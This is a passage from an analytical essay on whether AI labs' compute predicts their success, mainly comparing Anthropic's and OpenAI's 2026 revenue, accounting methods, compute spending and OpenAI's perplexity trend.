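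The compute ranks are uncertain too. If the errors in the estimates are independent and roughly follow the published intervals, there is nearly a 40% chance that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, and about a one-in-three chance that Meta's lab had more than Anthropic. If both were true, the correlation would fall from 0.82 to about 0.4, even with the favourable order of models. The compute order has probably changed since then. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e by the middle of 2026, after subtracting Colossus 1.

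Ranking the companies by the chips they *own* puts Google first and Meta second, with OpenAI and Anthropic last because they rent nearly everything. This ranking correlates negatively with model quality for every possible order of the other three labs, so the missing scores couldn't make the correlation positive. Anyone who picked the leading labs by chip ownership would have done worse than by guessing.

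### How Anthropic passed OpenAI

OpenAI entered 2026 with about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic and more than twice the revenue. Anthropic's revenue run rate was $9 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined run rate at about $30 billion, which leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI.

In April, OpenAI argued in its memo to investors that its computing infrastructure gave it a structural lead and that Anthropic was short of compute (Quartz, 2026). The memo was right about the shortage, since Anthropic was limiting its customers' usage and soon agreed to rent Colossus 1. But it was a poor guide to which company would sell more, because Anthropic's sales were higher than OpenAI's in the quarter that had just begun, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). Dario Amodei had been more accurate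 in December 2025, when he thought Anthropic could overtake OpenAI in revenue (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic almost certainly had less compute than OpenAI when it moved ahead. It had 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. Colossus 1 added about 280,000 and growth at the Indiana campus added about 200,000, which brought the total to about 1.67 million by the end of June 2026. The chips it was renting at Colossus 2 could have added about 240,000 more, and it may have had other new chips. OpenAI's compute was on course to triple during 2026, and steady growth at that rate would put it at about 3.0 million by the end of June.

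The size of Anthropic's revenue lead depends on the accounting method, because only Anthropic counts the full value of its sales through cloud companies. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion by OpenAI's own method. The widely reported figure of $70 billion was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method to OpenAI.

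Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion on 31 October and about $71 billion a month earlier, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. OpenAI had estimated early in the year that its own method would reduce Anthropic's figure by about 27%. If that is still true, the comparison looks like this:

| Method | OpenAI, September–October | Anthropic, 30 September | Anthropic, 31 October |
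|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | about $70 billion | $71 billion | $81 billion |
| OpenAI's | $50 billion | about $52 billion | about $59 billion |

Anthropic and OpenAI were nearly level at the end of September by either method, so headlines that compare Anthropic's $81 billion with OpenAI's $50 billion exaggerate the gap.

One busy month can also raise Anthropic's run rate a lot, because the company calculates it by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. Revenue for the whole third quarter was $17.0 billion, or only $68 billion a year at that pace.

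By late November, Parekh judged that Anthropic led OpenAI in revenue and compute commitments, and that the two were roughly level on models and market value. OpenAI probably still had more chips in use, since it planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter, but about half of that went to expensive short-term compute, so it got fewer chips per dollar.

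### Revenue also buys chips

Even a strong correlation between compute and success wouldn't show which caused which. In the "compute feedback loop" that You and Bye describe, better AI brings in revenue, the revenue pays for compute, and the compute produces better AI, so a lab might have many chips because it was already winning.

Anthropic's accounts fit this fairly well. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while its spending on compute was not quite four times as high, going by the figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The quarterly figures, mostly from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, show the order more clearly:

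| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth | Compute and infrastructure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | $3.4 billion | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $5.6 billion | about 64% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $9.9 billion | about 78% |

Anthropic's revenue jumped in the second quarter and its compute spending grew fastest in the third, as one would expect if it was buying compute to keep up with its customers. The $5 billion of short-term compute suggests the same, since a company that had planned for this demand would have had cheaper capacity ready. But two growth rates are very little evidence, and some of the capacity that arrived in the third quarter came from contracts Anthropic had signed much earlier.

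The third quarter also counts against the idea that more compute leads directly to more sales. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled that quarter because its models had become less attractive relative to its rivals'. People disliked several versions of Opus, customers worried about how long Anthropic kept data from Fable, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months.

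Measuring compute a year before ranking the models, as in the table of five labs, removes only part of the problem. A lab with excellent researchers in 2025 could raise money for chips that year and still have excellent researchers in 2026. It would then have more compute and better models even if the chips had contributed nothing.

Google and Meta are useful comparisons because advertising has paid for most of their chips, so their compute is a weaker sign of how well their AI was already selling. Parekh counts neither among the two companies competing for the lead. This suggests that being able to afford a lot of chips isn't enough to lead, although two companies are too few to tell how much the chips helped.

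A cleaner test would follow a lab that gained or lost chips for a reason unrelated to its models. The American rule on remote access to chips may create such a case. If Moonshot loses its overseas compute and its releases slow down, while those of similar Chinese labs with chips in China do not, the lost compute would be a likely cause.

### Seventeen times the compute

Following one company over time avoids comparing labs with different researchers and methods. In November 2026, OpenAI published an internal measure of its base models going back to GPT-3.5. The measure is the logarithm of perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better. Parekh read the values from OpenAI's chart and found that GPT-4 scored about 0.91, the score barely changed from late 2023 to 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached about 0.76 in late 2026. He calculates that the score fell about five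 times as much in 2026 as in the previous three years combined.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold during 2024 and 2025, but the score barely changed in those years. The score fell sharply in 2026, when compute was on course to grow a little more than threefold. Someone who knew exactly how many chips OpenAI had would have expected most of the improvement too early.

The chips may still have been important. OpenAI may have needed the clusters it built in 2025 to train its 2026 models, which would have delayed the benefit by about a year. It had also shifted more effort to reinforcement learning, which improved reasoning in ways that perplexity doesn't measure. GPT-5 was much more useful than GPT-4, even though the base models of those years had similar perplexity.
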